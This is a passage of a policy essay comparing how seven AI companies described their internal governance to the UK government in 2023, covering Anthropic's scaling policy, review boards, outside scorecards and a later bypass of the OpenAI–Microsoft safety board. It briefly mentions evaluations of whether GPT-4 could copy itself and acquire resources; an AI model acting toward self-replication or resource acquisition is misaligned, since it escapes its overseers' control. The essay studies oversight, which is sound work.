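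The difficulty of defining culture does not explain why DSIT left out formal arrangements such as a chief risk officer or a protected reporting channel.

The argument against treating culture so briefly is that the catalogue's formal checks depend on people who are willing to use them. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a safety culture as one that makes it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one, or for an employee to refuse to proceed when failure is foreseeable. The NCSC warns that an organisation encourages people to keep quiet if it seems to value an absence of reported problems.

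Calder, the invented company, could have this problem even in its careful version. Suppose its model had broken into only 4 of the 10 simulated networks, one short of the threshold, and a junior tester then realised that those networks were better defended than most real ones. The risk team would repeat the test on the same networks and get the same score. The chief scientist would have no reason to pause, and an auditor would find the paperwork in order. Only the tester would know that the score was misleading, and she might remember that the last colleague to delay a launch missed a promotion. DSIT didn't suggest a protected way to report concerns or bonuses that don't depend on the launch date, either of which would make it easier for her to speak up.

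## What seven companies said about their own governance in October 2023

The government asked the seven companies about nine subjects, and governance was not one of them. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) seems to copy the government's questions above the company's own answers. On scaling, officials asked for any draft or enacted policy on how the company decides to develop and deploy more capable models. They also asked when the company would consider it unsafe to continue, and when it would tell a government about a risk.

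Officials used the word "governance" only when they asked how quickly a company fixes reported flaws and deals with misuse after release. They did not ask about boards, named officers, separation of roles or culture, so the companies volunteered most of what they wrote on these matters. A company that did not mention its board was therefore not avoiding a question.

### Who approved the policy

Only Anthropic already had a full scaling policy, so no other company could say who had approved one. Its answer to the first question, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, covers its safety levels and its commitment to pause, but not its board or any responsible officer. The rules on the board and the responsible officer are in version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) itself, which took effect on 19 September (Anthropic, 2023).

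The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. In 2023 Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add significant risk. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company would pause training if a model came close to a level before the matching safeguards were in place.

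Anthropic announced that its board had formally approved its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The board must also approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic set up the trust to choose some of its directors, and in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* presented it as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the long-term effects of AI. The trustees can object to a change, but the RSP does not require the board to take their advice.

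The company must also note each change in the published policy before acting on it. DSIT later suggested board sign-off without specifying whether changes needed a vote, which Anthropic already required. The rule matters most after a bad test result. If a model in training sets off one of Anthropic's warning tests and staff conclude that the test was too cautious, they may write a new one, but they must update the policy before training continues, and that takes a board vote. Managers therefore can't replace an inconvenient test on their own. The process is weaker at the earlier step, because the RSP does not specify who decides that a test was too cautious.

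As one broad exception, Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly. It said it would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to document and test its procedures for pausing. The financial promise matters because a company that would run out of money during a pause has a strong reason to doubt a test result that would require one. The RSP has changed a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

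The other companies' answers on scaling contain nothing similar to these approval rules. OpenAI was still writing its policy, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI for information on how the models were developed. Inflection described a phased approach, with safety checks at each increase in scale, but set no thresholds for dangerous abilities.

Amazon explained how it assessed its Titan models and judged that they added no safety risk compared with a baseline such as access to the internet. It listed questions that scientists would have to settle, such as how to define a capability, instead of saying when it would be unsafe to continue. Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) relied on the White House commitments, which contain no rule on when to hold back a model. In four separate answers, Meta used almost the same words to explain why it had joined the commitments.

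### Google DeepMind's councils

Most of the companies said more about reviewing individual models than about approving a policy. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) gives the fullest account of an internal process. When researchers propose a new model or an update, a team called Responsible Development and Innovation works out whether it poses ethical or safety risks. If it might, that team and the developers complete a standard assessment of the risks, benefits and planned safeguards, and revise it as the work goes on.

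The assessment then goes to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders from different teams and functions. The council had met regularly for more than five years. It considers the assessment alongside model test results, then "makes recommendations" on whether development or release should go ahead and on what conditions.

Google DeepMind did not say who receives these recommendations or whether that person can reject them. An advisory council can still be powerful if executives rarely overrule it, but an outsider would need its records to know how often they do. Rotating the council's members brings in people from across the company and makes it harder for one group to dominate, but the leaders who approve a model may have left the council by the time its problems appear.

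Google had a separate Responsible AI Council, with senior executives among its members, to assess new and high-risk issues in developing and releasing models. Having two councils creates a risk that each will rely on the other to object, and Google DeepMind did not explain how they divided the work or which made the final decision.

The company was also exploring an expert committee for its future models. Before training, staff would put each model in a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models. During training, they would check that it wasn't performing far better than predicted. Each category would have its own recommended safeguards, and a team that wanted to relax them would have to submit the model to the committee.

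This design is sensible because the stricter safeguards stay in place unless someone makes a good case for weakening them. But Google DeepMind gave no timetable for the committee and did not say who would sit on it.

Google DeepMind also said that how well a model must score to be "safe enough" is a normative question, one about values as well as facts, and that someone must settle it "in a legitimate way". It did not say what would make the decision legitimate. The bodies it described for making such decisions consisted of its own or Google's leaders, apart from the expert committee, whose members it did not specify. People outside the company who would bear the risk had no clear part in the decision.

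### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board, which had more formal power. It approved decisions by either company to release a model above a certain capability threshold. The companies described the board separately, and Microsoft gave more detail on how it worked.

Microsoft said the board's procedures dated from 2021, before any government asked for them. The two companies had jointly set the thresholds for a review, which could take place before a model's first release or before its later use in another product. Teams from both companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The write-up covered deliberate attacks on the model and, "as appropriate", evaluations by third parties. An auditor would want documents like these, but neither company offered to publish them.

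OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was the first release to qualify for review by the board, and Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the board reviewed the other models after GPT-4 and before October 2023. In that case, the board's procedures existed for some time before any model met the threshold for review, and the model behind the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not meet it.

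OpenAI said the board dealt only with decisions to release a model, not with earlier ones such as whether to train a model of a certain size. At Calder, the invented company whose model crossed its cyber threshold during training, a board like this would have had no formal role until someone proposed a release. DSIT wanted companies to assess risks before training as well.

When describing the board, neither company said who sat on it, what the threshold was or what would happen if they disagreed. A joint board has the advantage that each company's staff can question the other's work. But both companies expected to earn money from the same models, so neither was a disinterested check on the other.

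### OpenAI's promised framework

OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, which would write and maintain a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The policy would set up a governance structure for accountability and oversight across the development process, including decisions made before release. OpenAI planned to use what it had learned from the review of GPT-4. It did not say who would make the decisions, whether the board of directors would have a role, or how staff could challenge the decisions.

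OpenAI later changed the policy's name to the Preparedness Framework and edited its response to match. The older name still appears in a quotation in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, posted on 31 October by Nate Soares under the username So8res (2023). Soares is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants companies to stop building ever more capable AI. OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of the framework on 18 December.

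OpenAI said it avoided the term "responsible scaling" because a model's abilities can jump without an increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. A footnote in Anthropic's RSP defines scaling to include algorithmic improvements, so both companies meant to cover the same cases.

### Microsoft's own reviews

After the joint board approved a model, Microsoft separately reviewed each product that used it. A model can behave differently inside a product, where engineers can add filters or limit the length of conversations, as they did with Bing Chat. The second review checked before release whether such safeguards worked. Microsoft did not say which body made the final decision at this stage.

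Microsoft sent difficult questions to its Responsible AI Council, which brought together leaders from research, engineering and policy. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chaired the council. Below the council, each product group had staff responsible for AI standards, who worked with accountable vice presidents and a central Office of Responsible AI.

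This is the clearest reporting structure in any of the responses, and the council's chairs were senior enough to have influence. Scott was also the executive vice president for AI, so he helped judge the risks of work in his own field. Companies often have the same people build a technology and judge its risks, since the people who understand it best tend to be its builders. DSIT's advice on separating roles addressed this problem.

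### Who could stop a release at the other companies

Inflection made the strongest claim about stopping a release. Its *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) said that the company's safety team did not answer to any product or technical team and could make "hard, sometimes internally unpopular decisions", such as delaying a launch or scrapping a feature. A model that failed the company's internal tests could not launch.

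Inflection's example standards cover harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit content. These are important for a consumer chatbot, but they are quite different from the catastrophic risks that concerned Anthropic and OpenAI. Inflection had begun to look at biosecurity and was expanding its tests to other dangerous fields. It did not say who the safety team reported to. If the team reported to the chief executive, its independence from product managers would not protect it from a chief executive who was keen to launch.

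AGORA dates Inflection's response to 30 October, three days after the government published the others. So8res also called the company a late addition, which probably explains why DSIT's press release lists only six companies.

Amazon had a firm rule on cyber security. Its cloud division tested every new product and major feature before launch, and no service could launch until staff had dealt with all significant security risks. Amazon did not write a similar rule for the other risks of its AI models, possibly because it considered those risks low. It also did not describe a council or a safety team with authority over its models.

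Meta did not describe a body that reviews its models. It ran each dataset for its Llama 2 model through a standard privacy review, and consulted outside councils on young people's online safety. Meta published the weights of some models, and acknowledged that an open-source licence did not suit every model. But it did not say who decides which models to keep closed, which is a serious omission because a company can't take back weights it has published.

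### Named people and separate roles

Anthropic made a "Responsible Scaling Officer" responsible for overseeing its scaling policy. The officer must make sure staff carry out the commitments properly and must report to the board and the trust every quarter, noting any deficiencies. The officer must report substantial failures sooner. Both bodies also receive test results promptly.

This arrangement gives the officer a direct route to the directors, which DSIT did not ask for. The officer checks compliance, but the RSP does not identify who holds the post or give that person power to stop training or release. The RSP is more specific about what staff must do if a model passes a safety level during training. They must lock down its weights at once and bring together people including the chief executive and the head of information security to consider deleting the weights.

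OpenAI named the leaders of its research teams, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but it did not say that any of them had a role in approving releases. At Inflection, the chief executive and the legal team reviewed all training data, one of the decisions for which DSIT's background notes suggested clear responsibility. Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta named no individual as responsible for such decisions.

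Google DeepMind and Microsoft both described separating testing from development. At Google DeepMind, dedicated teams tested models with "held-out" evaluations, which are kept apart from the tests developers use to improve a model. If developers could practise on the same tests, a good score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The results went to the company's governance bodies. Microsoft's AI Red Team was independent of the groups that built models and products, and the company was still introducing a process to make sure that this team examined every high-risk generative AI product.

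Amazon applied the principle mainly to security and code. It separated duties so that no one person had too much access, and required a second engineer to inspect new code. It also used test results from teams that had not built the service being tested. Amazon did not mention a similar two-person rule for releasing a model.

### What outsiders could check

Nearly all the companies used outside testers or planned to. OpenAI, for example, had let the Alignment Research Center test whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. Such tests assess the model but don't show whether the company follows its own policy.

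OpenAI, Amazon and Google DeepMind described outside checks on their own conduct, all in security. OpenAI commissioned audits under SOC 2, a widely used standard for security controls, and let customers see the reports. Independent assessors checked Amazon's controls, and Google DeepMind sometimes used outside experts. Auditors can do this work because the industry agreed long ago on what good security looks like, but in 2023 there was no equivalent standard for scaling policies.

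Anthropic came closest to promising an audit of the policy itself. In a sketch of what level 4 might require, it suggested that external audits should help verify its safeguards. But Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, and it warned that its early ideas would probably change a lot. For levels 2 and 3, it offered to publish test results "where possible" but did not offer a general audit of its compliance.

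So8res argued that a company's behaviour matters more than its written answers, and proposed panels of independent actuaries to estimate the danger from each company. None of the seven companies suggested anything similar. His colleague Matthew Gray, who contributed to the post, found little to evaluate in the write-ups unless a company disputed a question or answered it badly. That is a fair complaint about documents this general, but their details on governance differ enough to compare.

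Microsoft promised in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) to publish an annual report on how its governance systems worked and developed. This was the most relevant promise about telling governments how the companies run themselves. Inflection supported official channels for reporting on models but did not mention reporting on its own governance.

### The responses compared

The table compares the companies' statements with the catalogue's main governance requests. It covers the RSP and the scaling answer for Anthropic, the sections on scaling, testing and information sharing for Microsoft, and all nine subjects for the others. "Security only" means the company described an arrangement for cyber security but not for the wider risks of a model. The last row counts public documents because officials can read them.

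| Request | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Microsoft | Inflection | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board approval of the scaling policy | In place | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Named decision-maker | In place, for compliance | Not mentioned | Planned | In place | In place, for training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
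| Body that reviews models | Not mentioned | In place | In place | In place | In place | Security only | Not mentioned |
| Power of that body to block a release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In place | In place | In place | Security only | Not mentioned |
| Separation of roles | Not mentioned | In place | Not mentioned | In place | In place | In place | Not mentioned |
| Outside verification | Planned | Security only | Security only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Security only | Not mentioned |
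| Channel for staff concerns | Planned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Continuing reports on governance | In place | In place | Not mentioned | Planned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Some of these marks are generous. OpenAI's "planned" for a named decision-maker is based on its general promise of a structure for accountability. Google DeepMind's mark in the last row is based on regular public reports about its approach to risk, which may contain little about who decides what. Anthropic's mark for blocking a release is arguably harsh, because the RSP forbids release without the right safeguards, though it doesn't make any particular body responsible for enforcing this.

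A company may have had an arrangement that its document did not mention. Amazon and Meta, for example, did not mention a board audit committee, although US rules require listed companies like them to have one. "In place" means only that a company said it had an arrangement.

### Existing bodies and promised ones

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Inflection mostly described bodies that already existed. OpenAI described one existing body and promised a broader structure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the most complete set of written rules, but it was five weeks old when the government published the responses and had not yet been tested on a model. Google DeepMind's council had been working for years, but the company's rules for dangerous future models were still only ideas. In October 2023, no company could show both a detailed policy on catastrophic risk and a long record of applying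 it.

The companies also differed on which decisions their arrangements covered. Anthropic's rules and Google DeepMind's council applied to development as well as release. The Deployment Safety Board, Inflection's safety team and Amazon's security review dealt with release. Release is easier to check because a launch has a date and a product that people can examine. Training can go on for months without an obvious moment for a decision, unless a policy creates one. Anthropic's policy did so by requiring new tests each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months.

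In their statements, none of the seven companies gave an example of a release that a council, board or safety team had refused or delayed. Inflection said that its team could make unpopular decisions but did not say whether it had made any. Google DeepMind credited its council with encouraging new safeguards in some cases, such as the watermarking tool SynthID, which is some evidence that the council had influence. The companies may have had commercial reasons not to disclose refusals, but readers lacked the kind of evidence that Gomez and colleagues later told auditors to look for.

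### Staff concerns and culture

Anthropic was the only company to promise a channel for staff who believed it was breaking its scaling policy. The channel would allow anonymous reports and have "an appropriate reporting chain". But Anthropic committed to creating it only "as part of reaching ASL-3", the third safety level, and its models were then at level 2.

The delay could leave an employee without the channel when she needed it. She might believe that a model had already reached level 3 and that managers were refusing to admit it, but the company might not have built the channel because its managers thought the model was still at level 2. The junior tester at Calder, who realised that a test had made a model look safer than it was, would be in the same position. Anthropic could have opened the channel at once with little effort or expense.

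Amazon said in one sentence that it fostered a culture in which everyone who develops or deploys its services shares responsibility for security. Anthropic similarly wanted regular security training to give all employees a "security mindset". Google DeepMind trained its staff in safety, security and Google's AI principles, but did not discuss whether staff felt able to object to a decision. OpenAI and Meta wrote nothing about their staff's attitudes to safety.

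The companies treated culture much as DSIT did, as part of security. The questions don't mention culture, so the companies can't have copied this from them. A likely reason is that security teams have spent decades persuading colleagues to lock screens and report suspicious emails, and know how to talk about it, whereas companies had less practice in asking engineers to question a launch.

Of all the responses, Inflection's remark about unpopular decisions comes closest to the safety culture that the IAEA described. Inflection acknowledged that a safety team will sometimes annoy its colleagues and that the company should let it do so, but applied this only to the safety team. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a danger would have had to persuade that team to act, and Inflection did not say how she could reach it or what would protect her if her manager objected.

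## How outside researchers scored the companies against the catalogue

Fifteen researchers scored six of the companies on all 42 practices within four days of the catalogue's publication. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues posted the results as a rapid review on 31 October 2023, on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The group included AI safety researchers, forecasters, experts on regulation and people who work on language model security. They did not score Inflection, probably because its response came out late.

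### The Leverhulme Centre's scores

A company got 2 points for each practice its published policy met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it failed to meet, up to a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every mark. The reviewers then converted the totals to letter grades, from an A for 90% or more to an F for anything below 50%. The table gives the reviewers' percentages and main comments, along with the points and letter grades worked out from these rules.

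| Company | Score | Points | Grade | Did well on | Lost most points on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Responsible capability scaling | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Most areas, fairly well | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Security | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Safety research | Responsible capability scaling |
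| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Physical security of data centres | Model reporting |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Safety research | Security and preventing misuse |

Much of the difference between the top scores came from responsible capability scaling, where seven practices were worth a total of 14 points and only Anthropic had published a policy. OpenAI and Microsoft both lost points because OpenAI's policy was unfinished and Microsoft had referred readers to it instead of describing its own. Anthropic lost points on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about its users' data.

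Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI effectively tied. One "maybe" in place of a "meets" would account for the difference between 75% and 74%.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because they are shares of points rather than of practices met. The reviewers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices, but Anthropic could have reached that score, 69 points, by clearly meeting as few as 27 of the 42 practices and getting a "maybe" on the other 15. At most, it clearly met 34. A company with a "maybe" on every practice would have scored 50%, more than Meta did.

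According to the reviewers, the practices that no company met included inviting outsiders to examine training data and preparing for the worst kinds of misuse. Preparing for such misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly, is partly a matter of governance. No company did particularly well on sharing information with governments either.

Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety. The reviewers took this as a sign that DSIT had worded the practice too broadly, and suggested narrowing it in a later edition.

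### How little governance counted

Practice 7, the only one devoted to accountability and internal checks, was worth 2 points out of 84, so a company could have written nothing about its board, its decision-makers or outside verification and still scored almost 98%. The three practices on labelling AI-generated material were worth 6 points.

Some other practices include governance measures, such as telling the authorities when a model meets a risk threshold. But at most seven of the 42 practices include any, and several of those also cover much else. A company that scored zero on all seven and full marks on the rest would have scored 83% overall, higher than Anthropic.

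The method was also poor at separating strong arrangements from weak ones. In the careful version of Calder, the invented company, the board approved the scaling policy and a separate risk team checked the results. In the minimal version, the chief executive approved the policy alone and both testers worked for the head of product. The careful version would get 2 points for practice 7. The minimal version might well get 1, because DSIT made board sign-off and separate roles optional, and a scorer who can't tell whether an arrangement is "robust" will tend to choose "maybe". This practice would put the two versions about one percentage point apart.

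The reviewers put their marks for each practice in an open spreadsheet, where readers could enter different marks and see how the totals changed. Their article gives totals and comments, but no separate figure for practice 7. In the article, the reviewers commented that Amazon did not commit to third-party audits and that Anthropic needed to share more with external auditors and governments. They did not mention boards, officers responsible for a scaling policy, or separating the people who assess risks from those who make decisions. So a reader of the article would not learn that Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its policy, or that two senior executives chaired Microsoft's Responsible AI Council.

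### A closer look at Anthropic's policy

In March 2024, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, took a narrower approach in *Responsible Scaling*. They compared one policy, Anthropic's RSP, with the catalogue's section on responsible capability scaling, and did not give marks.

They counted 27 sub-recommendations in that section. Four researchers each chose six they thought essential, meaning that a scaling policy without them would not significantly reduce catastrophic risk. After discussing their disagreements, they kept the eight that at least half of them supported. The eight cover risk assessment, monitoring, risk thresholds (two items, discussed together), safeguards, informing governments, preparing to pause, and external verification.

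The rest of practice 7, including board sign-off, named individuals and separate roles, did not make the list. This is only weak evidence that specialists considered internal governance unimportant, because four colleagues with six choices each had to leave out a lot. Most respondents to the 2023 expert survey had supported measures such as a board risk committee. The team argued that without external verification, nobody could reliably tell whether a model had passed a threshold and the company had responded. The same reasoning applies inside a company, because a board can't reliably tell either if no one is responsible for informing it.

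Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned external audits only for AI Safety Level 4. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted them to begin at level 3, where the added risk of catastrophic misuse is already substantial. Anthropic planned to work with outside experts to design its tests for biological and cyber risks, but did not commit to having outsiders verify the results. The researchers thought auditors should check both whether the tests work and what each model scored.

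The researchers compared this with aviation, where manufacturers inspect their suppliers and public authorities inspect the manufacturers. Their example is the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024 after failures in that chain. The example is slightly awkward, since aviation had the outside checks and the fault still got through.

**Informing governments.** DSIT had asked companies to notify the authorities whenever a model met a risk threshold, but the RSP mentioned governments only in its exception for extreme emergencies. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended that Anthropic set a specific trigger for notifying governments well below "imminent global catastrophe", perhaps at level 3 or 4.

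The researchers were also concerned about the thresholds, which matter to governance because an auditor can't confirm that a model is below a vague limit. Level 3 began at a "significant increase" in misuse risk, and experts could easily disagree about what is significant. For level 4, Anthropic's provisional test was whether AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that AI would have to add about as much risk as already existed without it.

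The researchers cited an estimate that the existing risk of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year. The most permissive limit they found in other industries for an event on that scale was 0.01% a year. A threshold based on existing risk also changes with that risk. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before level 4 applied. A company could also pick whichever estimate of the existing risk suited it.

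The team therefore preferred absolute limits, and tentatively suggested starting level 4 within the range that other industries treat as the maximum. They acknowledged that very low probabilities are hard to measure. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because an auditor couldn't observe a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe any more than they could observe a "significant increase" in risk.

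Overall, the researchers admired Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and wanted other companies to copy its commitments to pause and to prepare for pausing. But Anthropic, which had the highest score in October, had not promised an outside check of its test results at level 3 and had promised governments almost no information.

### Readers who judged the responses as a whole

Nate Soares, writing as So8res, judged the policies against the danger rather than the catalogue and concluded that none was "close to adequate". He would have given all six companies an F, although he thought some deserved a much higher F than others.

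Soares's judgement depends on his view that any technical progress towards AI smarter than people carries an unacceptable risk. The most careful companies had given vague conditions under which they would stop scaling up. He wanted companies to stand still instead, unless specified conditions showed that they needed to continue. Someone who thinks current models are fairly safe has little reason to accept his grades. The grades also give companies little incentive to improve, since a company that improved a great deal would still get an F.

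Soares's criticism of the government is easier to accept without sharing that view. He thought most of its requests were fine but that independent risk assessments were glaringly absent. The catalogue did ask for external evaluators and for verification of scaling policies. Soares proposed going further than either the catalogue or the government's questions, with panels of actuaries that would help decide whether each company should be allowed to continue. In principle, he wrote, companies would pay the public something like an insurance premium for the risk.

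Soares's ranking is more informative than his grades. He put Anthropic first and OpenAI close behind, followed at some distance by Google DeepMind and Microsoft, then Amazon, with Meta last. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the documents more closely, considered Anthropic and OpenAI about equal. OpenAI came fourth in the Leverhulme Centre's scores, where it lost points for a policy it had not yet published, whereas Soares and Gray gave it credit for taking catastrophic risks seriously.

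Gray also thought Google DeepMind's answers were as good as Microsoft's or better in all nine areas. He pointed out that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks or catastrophes, while Google DeepMind gave the example of an AI system helping someone to build a bioweapon. Soares had placed Microsoft higher but changed his mind after hearing this. Both companies scored 75% on the checklist. This may be because Microsoft's security section was strong, and security had more practices, and therefore more points, than any other process.

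The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to these assessments after the summit in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. He described Soares as "the world's toughest crowd", but he also objected to grading companies on a curve and one answer at a time. He agreed with most of the Leverhulme Centre's ranking but thought OpenAI clearly deserved second place, partly because it had spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. Yet he acknowledged that OpenAI's written policy committed it to nothing, and past caution does not guarantee that a company will be careful under more pressure.

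Mowshowitz read Anthropic's RSP on the assumption that the people in charge could not be trusted. He thought this was the right test for any such policy, because other companies might copy it and their leaders would be under great pressure. The test is especially good for governance, since checks and balances matter most when the person at the top wants to ignore the rules.

Mowshowitz also quoted Paul Christiano, one of the main originators of responsible scaling, on the rule that Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy. Christiano thought the rule would make the company decide deliberately and was much better than nothing, but he would have preferred effective independent oversight. Mowshowitz answered that a company should be free to strengthen its policy and needs oversight only when it wants to weaken it. This seems right, although he accepted that it could make companies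 more reluctant to promise anything. The checklist had no way to record whether a company's rules treated these two kinds of change differently.

### Whether the catalogue was a menu or a standard

The scores are based on the assumption that a good company would follow all 42 practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described them as best practices that companies "should be following". Anderson-Samways and colleagues also called the section on scaling a list of best practices, and Mowshowitz used the same phrase for the whole catalogue in *On the UK Summit*.

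The UK government had called the catalogue "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and said in its press release that safety best practices "have not yet been established" for frontier AI. On this reading, a company that adopted 25 practices suited to its models had not fallen short by omitting the other 17.

Meta lost points for failing to control the misuse of its models, which it partly could not do because it had published the weights of some of them. DSIT acknowledged in the catalogue that many methods of preventing misuse are unavailable to a company that does this. The low score was fair if the catalogue was a standard, because Meta had chosen a way of releasing models that made the standard impossible to meet. If the catalogue was a list of options, some of the practices did not apply to Meta, but the scorers had no mark for "does not apply". Which reading is right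 depends on how dangerous the models were, because DSIT directed these methods at higher-risk models and saw benefits in publishing low-risk ones.

But the government had encouraged the stricter reading, and could have expected researchers to measure the companies against the catalogue. It said the catalogue would help people "understand, interpret and compare" the companies' policies, which requires something to compare them against. In its press release, it also quoted Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, who said that the practices set "a new bar".

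Comparing the companies practice by practice was therefore a reasonable use of the document. The single total is harder to defend because it treats every practice as equally important and as relevant to every company, and DSIT claimed neither. Some companies may also have scored zero on practices they were never asked about, since they were replying to the government's letter and not to the catalogue.

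### Scoring documents instead of conduct

The reviewers judged what companies had written. They described Amazon's response as quite short and less detailed than the others, and it lost some of its points for subjects it had not mentioned. A company could get half marks for a vague sentence about a practice, but nothing for a practice it did well and left out. This favours long documents and gives companies an easy way to raise their scores. Gray noticed a related problem with the details companies gave. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, and he doubted that the difference meant anything.

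*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) separates three criteria that a single score combines. Effectiveness includes whether good evidence supports a policy's thresholds and safeguards. Adherence is whether the company will follow the policy, and assurance is whether outsiders can confirm that it does. Boards, named officers and audits mainly affect adherence and assurance. The Leverhulme Centre's method put most of these measures under practice 7, which was worth 2 of the 84 points.

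The reviewers called their work a rapid review and asked for criticism and more detailed analysis. They argued that comparing companies would encourage them to make commitments, show them where to improve and start a "race to the top". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same phrase about scaling policies at the summit. Mowshowitz objected to the grading but welcomed the chance to examine the companies' responses and push for better ones.

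Stelling and colleagues give four reasons for scoring company frameworks in public. Companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Detailed scores show each company its gaps, and they also inform regulators, investors and campaigners. Once one company has made a commitment, its rivals find it harder to argue that the commitment is impractical. This last reason fits October 2023 well, because Anthropic had already published a scaling policy with board approval, so other companies could not easily say that it was too early to write one.

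It is hard to tell whether the scores changed anything. The reviewers made publishing scaling policies their first priority, and OpenAI released its framework seven weeks later, but it had promised one before the review appeared. A company that wanted a better score would have had little reason to start with governance, because labelling AI-generated content could earn three times as many points as practice 7. Later scorings, including Stelling and colleagues' study and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grade governance separately, so good marks for security can't obscure weak accountability.

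## What became of the companies' governance promises, November 2023 to 2026

Three weeks after the government published the company responses, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and the directors who had opposed him left. One of those directors' complaints concerned a review process that OpenAI and Microsoft had just described to the UK.

A company is easier to hold to a promise if someone is responsible for it, it has a deadline and outsiders can check it. The table shows whether the main governance promises, as they stood in October 2023, met these conditions. They include OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI.

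| Promise | Owner | When due | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft: a joint board approves powerful models | Deployment Safety Board | Before each release | None |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for safety research | Nobody named to supply it | Over four years | None |
| OpenAI: a policy on catastrophic risk | Aleksander Madry's team | No date | None |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Responsible Scaling Officer | When a model nears the next safety level | None before level 4 |
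| Anthropic: an anonymous channel for staff | Nobody named | On reaching level 3 | None |
| Google DeepMind: an expert committee on relaxing safeguards | Nobody named | No date | None |
| Microsoft: an annual report on governance | Nobody named | Every year | Anyone can see whether it appears |
| Inflection: a safety team that can delay a launch | The safety team | At each launch | None |

### OpenAI's board and the test in India

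When OpenAI and Microsoft told the UK about their joint Deployment Safety Board, neither mentioned that Microsoft had bypassed it. The evidence came out later, some of it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated the model, according to the May 2026 news report *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The deployment almost certainly took place before October 2023, because the board had reviewed GPT-4 by then.

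Campbell thought OpenAI should set strong precedents while the technology was still fairly weak, and have safety processes that people followed reliably. She did not think this model posed a huge risk.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives a similar account, based on insiders. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the companies' joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India.

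Some of these witnesses had fallen out with Altman. Musk runs a competing AI company and wanted their testimony to damage OpenAI. Campbell conceded in court that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. But according to both the book and the testimony, the test went ahead without the joint board's approval.

The Deployment Safety Board's process failed even though it was clear who was responsible for it and when the board should act. Microsoft could release a model without asking the board, so the board could block a release only if Microsoft submitted the model first. People outside the two companies had no way of finding out about the failure, and OpenAI's own directors seem to have learned of it late.

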